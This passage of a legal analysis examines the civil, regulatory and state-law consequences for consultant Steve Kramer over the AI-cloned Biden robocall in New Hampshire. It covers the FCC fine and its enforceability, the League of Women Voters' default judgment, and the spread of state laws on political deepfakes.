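The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 prohibits spoofing caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A violation does not depend on what the caller says. Kramer could have broken the act without a voice clone if he had read the script himself while spoofing Sullivan's number. Playing the fake Biden message from his own number would not have been a violation. The commissioners treated the voice clone as evidence of his intent and a reason for a larger fine.

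To decide whether Kramer intended to defraud anyone, the FCC started from the common-law definition of fraud, which has five elements: the statement is false, it concerns something material, the speaker knows it is false, the speaker intends to deceive, and someone acts on it. The commission dropped the fifth element because the act punishes the intent, whether or not the fraud succeeds. It found three falsehoods in the call: that Biden had recorded it, that a voter could not take part in both the primary and the November election, and that it came from Sullivan's number, which listeners could call to get off the list.

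The second finding is the weakest. It depends on one reading of "save your vote," and the commission's evidence of what Kramer wanted voters to believe was the script itself. The other two are hard to dispute because Kramer chose the voice and the number to mislead people about the source of the call, even if he meant it as a warning.

The commission also found that Kramer intended to harm both voters and Sullivan. It has long treated strangers' calls to the owner of a spoofed number as a harm. Kramer had told investigators that he used Sullivan's number because he knew she "would blow it up." A similar explanation helped him at his trial, but the FCC counted this one against him because it suggested he knew she would receive such calls. He could have argued that foreseeing the calls is different from wanting them, but he confirmed by email that he had received the notice of the proposed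 fine and never responded to its substance.

The FCC could have fined Kramer up to $14,067 per call. It started at its usual $1,000 per call, doubled that because it considered his conduct intentional, harmful and egregious, and applied the $2,000 rate to the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, for a total of $6 million. At the same rate, the fine for all 9,581 calls would have been about $19 million.

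Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented without attaching a statement to the order, but his reason was almost certainly procedural. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud through in-house proceedings, because the accused had a right to a jury. Simington wrote that September that he was "obligated to dissent" from any fine until the FCC worked out what the ruling meant for its own powers. Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024) reports that he was responding to a fine over advertisements for Hot Wheels toys. The law firm Perkins Coie (2025) says he voted against every FCC fine after *Jarkesy*, so we can infer little from his vote about what he thought of Kramer.

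The FCC proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo Telecom for its handling of caller ID authentication, the system phone companies use to vouch for the numbers they pass on. Lingo settled in August 2024, agreeing to pay $1 million, check the identities of its customers and upstream providers more thoroughly, and follow strict authentication procedures.

### Whether Kramer has to pay

Kramer was still refusing to pay in late November 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*. The Justice Department, which would have to collect the money, does not appear to have sued him for it.

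Kramer is within his rights not to pay the fine. AT&T and Verizon had challenged FCC fines on the same jury-trial ground that troubled Simington, and on June 4, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.*, but only because the fines are not binding. A person who ignores one owes no interest, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against him in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years of the order and prove the whole case again, before a jury if the defendant wants one. The FCC's findings carry no weight in that trial.

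The case concerned phone companies that had sold access to their customers' location data. Kramer's fine followed the same notice procedure, and the FCC named the same kind of collection suit as the remedy if he did not pay, so the ruling very probably covers him. Under that ruling, the fine survives the constitutional objection, but he owes nothing unless the government wins in court. The government has until late September 2029 to sue. When the FCC adopted the fine, its chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned robocallers that "we will find you and you will pay," but the agency could not force payment on its own.

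The government may never sue Kramer. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that the Justice Department weighs its resources and other priorities before bringing such a suit. If it did sue, a second jury would hear about the robocall, and the questions before it would be less favorable to Kramer because the caller ID law mentions neither candidates nor elections. The jurors could find against him without deciding whether Biden was a candidate or the primary was real. They would still have to decide what he intended, and his recorded interview would be available as evidence.

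### The League of Women Voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and the three voters, Fieseher, Marashio and Gingrich, had gone to federal court on March 14, 2024, ten weeks before the state announced its charges. They sued Kramer and the companies that had handled the calls, and they made four claims:

- Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing people over voting, or attempting to.
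- The Telephone Consumer Protection Act forbids calling a home line with an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent, subject to some exemptions.
- RSA 664:14-a, a New Hampshire election law, requires a prerecorded political message to identify who is behind it and who paid for it.
- RSA 664:14-b, its neighbor, forbids knowingly misrepresenting where a political call comes from.

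None of these laws requires proof of AI. The FCC confirmed on February 8, 2024, that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the telephone law, but the League did not need that ruling because Kramer's message was prerecorded.

The companies left the case first. Lingo and the plaintiffs agreed in March 2025 to dismiss the claims against it. In May, Life and Voice Broadcasting signed a *Consent Judgment* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, acknowledging that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" in violation of the Voting Rights Act. The settlement required no damages, but it did require a signed statement for every caller ID number a client wants to display and an employee to listen to each recording before the calls go out. Those checks would have made the call harder for Kramer, who would have had to sign for Sullivan's number and submit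 the fake Biden recording for screening.

Kramer never answered the suit. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Entry of Default as to Steve Kramer* (2024) records that the plaintiffs had properly served him with the papers. They could then ask for a default judgment, in which the court accepts the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true because the defendant has not answered. The court denied their first request because the companies were still fighting the case. It held a hearing on the second in September 2025, which Kramer did not attend.

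On October 17, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc recommended judgment against Kramer on all four claims. Nobody objected, and District Judge Steven McAuliffe, who had the final decision, approved her report in a one-paragraph order (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Order*, 2025). The order is dated November 20, although Insurance Journal (2025) and others date it a day later.

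Each of the three voters won $7,500. The telephone law provides $500 for a violation and the two state laws $1,000 each, for a total of $2,500, which Saint-Marc tripled because she found that Kramer had acted willfully and knowingly. She relied mainly on the FCC's order, which she called persuasive. The FCC had gathered a good deal of evidence, but Kramer contested neither its findings nor the lawsuit, so no defense had tested the basis for tripling the damages.

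The plaintiffs also wanted an injunction ordering Kramer not to violate the four laws. Saint-Marc thought this was too broad, since an injunction has to tell a person what he may not do, so she wrote five specific bans that apply nationwide. One forbids him to use automated dialing equipment for election calls carrying a recording that convincingly misrepresents what someone said, unless that person has consented. Another forbids false caller ID on any election call. Neither ban makes an exception for warnings or requires proof that he meant to keep anyone from voting.

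Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay this either. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote. But the court entered the default in August 2024, and the jury did not acquit him until June 2025, so the acquittal cannot explain why he failed to respond before the default. He may have had another good reason to keep quiet in the civil suit, since he was facing criminal charges at the time. Refusing to pay the $22,500 is riskier than refusing to pay the FCC, because he already owes it under a court judgment and the voters can go back to the court to enforce it.

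### Why the acquittal did not help him

Saint-Marc addressed the acquittal in a footnote. The civil claims arose under different statutes and required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the plaintiffs' account was more likely true than not. An acquittal shows only that the prosecution did not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a jury that thought Kramer was probably guilty would still have had to acquit him if it had such a doubt.

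The plaintiffs won by default, so they did not have to meet even the lower standard. The judgment is therefore poor evidence that a civil jury would have found against Kramer on the disputed facts. A jury might well have done so on the state-law and telephone claims, since he admitted most of what they require, but the Voting Rights Act claim was harder to prove.

The decision has limited value as precedent, although Caren Short, the League's director of legal and research, called the outcome a "critical precedent" against AI in elections. A district court's decision does not bind other courts, and no one argued the other side in this case. More seriously, federal courts disagree about whether private parties may sue under section 11(b). A court in Washington State allowed it in 2023, and one in Alabama refused in 2025. According to the League of Women Voters, the Justice Department had taken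 its side on the question. But Saint-Marc assumed "without deciding" that the plaintiffs could sue, so the next court will have to decide the question itself.

Another question is whether the call intimidated anybody. It was deceptive, but its tone was friendly and it made no open threats. The plaintiffs argued that it made implicit ones: a voter who took part in the primary might lose the chance to vote in November, or would be helping Trump. The companies moved to dismiss the claim, but the court held that the complaint plausibly alleged an attempt to intimidate or coerce. That ruling is more useful to future plaintiffs than the default judgment because the companies had argued against the claim. But the plaintiffs did not have to prove their case at that stage, and the settlements meant that no trial or appeal tested it.

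The voters' money does not depend on any of this. All of it came from the telephone law and the two New Hampshire statutes.

### Two state laws that fit the call

Those two statutes avoid nearly every issue the parties disputed in Laconia. RSA 664:14-b covers a call that advocates the success or defeat of a party, measure or person at an election, or that "contains any information about any candidate or party." Kramer's message mentioned both the Republicans and Donald Trump, so it qualifies even if the Democratic primary was a straw poll. The statute forbids knowingly misrepresenting the call's origin, and the text published by the New Hampshire General Court specifically includes displaying a false number. Kramer's admissions about Sullivan's number leave little to dispute. The statute does not require the caller to pose as a candidate or try to deter a voter.

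RSA 664:14-a is simpler still, because it requires disclosure whatever the caller's motive. Under Saint-Marc's injunction, which sets out the disclosures Kramer must make in future, a caller has 30 seconds to name the candidate, measure or organization behind a prerecorded political message and the person paying for it. The robocall did not name Kramer or anyone else as its sponsor.

The state could have used this law itself. Under the current text of the New Hampshire General Court's *Violations; Penalties*, the state justice department "shall impose" a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation of RSA 664:14-a it finds. The penalty would be $65,000 for the 13 recipients in the original charges. If all 9,581 calls were violations, it would be nearly $48 million, which a court would be unlikely to uphold against one consultant. However, a civil penalty cannot send anyone to prison, and a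 prosecutor who saw the call as an attack on an election might have thought that calling it a disclosure violation understated its seriousness.

The table compares the routes. For the four civil claims, it lists the standard that would have applied if Kramer had contested them.

| Law | Conduct to be proved | State of mind | Standard of proof | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter-suppression statute | Attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting, on deceptive or misleading grounds | Knowing | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Jury | Acquittal on 11 felonies |
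| Impersonation statute | Placing a call in which the caller falsely represents himself as a candidate | None in the text; the state alleged knowledge | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Jury | Acquittal on 11 misdemeanors |
| Truth in Caller ID Act | Causing a false or misleading caller ID | Knowledge, and intent to defraud, harm or wrongfully obtain something of value | None named in the FCC's order | FCC commissioners | $6 million fine, unpaid and not binding without a court judgment |
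| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | Intimidating, threatening or coercing a voter, or attempting to | Not discussed in the magistrate's report | Preponderance of the evidence | Federal judge, by default | Judgment for the plaintiffs, no damages |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Calling a home line with an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent | None for basic damages; willful or knowing for higher damages | Preponderance of the evidence | Federal judge, by default | $500 per voter, tripled |
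| RSA 664:14-a | Delivering a prerecorded political message without the required names, or causing its delivery | Knowledge, for someone who has others deliver it | Preponderance of the evidence | Federal judge, by default | $1,000 per voter, tripled |
| RSA 664:14-b | Misrepresenting the origin of a political call | Knowing | Preponderance of the evidence | Federal judge, by default | $1,000 per voter, tripled |

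### Laws aimed at deepfakes

Later in 2024, New Hampshire passed laws on deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings or images of real people saying or doing things they did not. The laws came too late for Kramer, because the Constitution does not allow a state to punish someone under a criminal law passed after the act. By October 2026, about 31 states regulated political deepfakes, and at least 28 of those required a disclosure on AI-made material, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026).

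Congress had set no federal standard. In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of a call. It was still working on its AI rules when Trump won that year's election, and a year later the Associated Press reported that the agency was leaning toward looser regulation. By then Trump was considering pressuring states to stop regulating AI. New Hampshire's attorney general was among 36 who wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose overriding state laws on the risks of AI.

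A disclosure requirement that covered phone calls would have suited the Kramer case well, because a jury could establish by listening that his message carried no notice that the voice was artificial. Texas, as Walker describes its law, instead bars AI-made ads within 30 days of an election if they are intended to influence the outcome. If a similar law had covered audio, Kramer's jury would still have faced much the same dispute about what he intended and whether the primary counted.

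In September 2026 Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint under the Texas law against the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. His campaign had run AI-made ads showing her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas." Goodwin argues that the law's 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign took the ads down, and a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody." A complaint is only a request for the authorities to act, and a prosecutor would first have to decide which date the 30 days are counted from, then consider the ad itself.

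Other candidates relied on lawyers' letters. Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for Congress in Wisconsin, sent one to her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden, over a video in which a fake version of her promised to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible." He replied with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist." In North Carolina, which has no law against AI in campaign ads, a Democratic challenger sent a similar letter to state senator Michael Lee.

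In the Texas and Wisconsin disputes, everyone knew which politician had released the fake, so nobody had to trace a phone call. The disagreement was over whether viewers would think it was real, and a ban that covered obvious jokes would conflict with the constitutional protection of parody. Kramer would have had a weak parody defense because he designed his call to be convincing.
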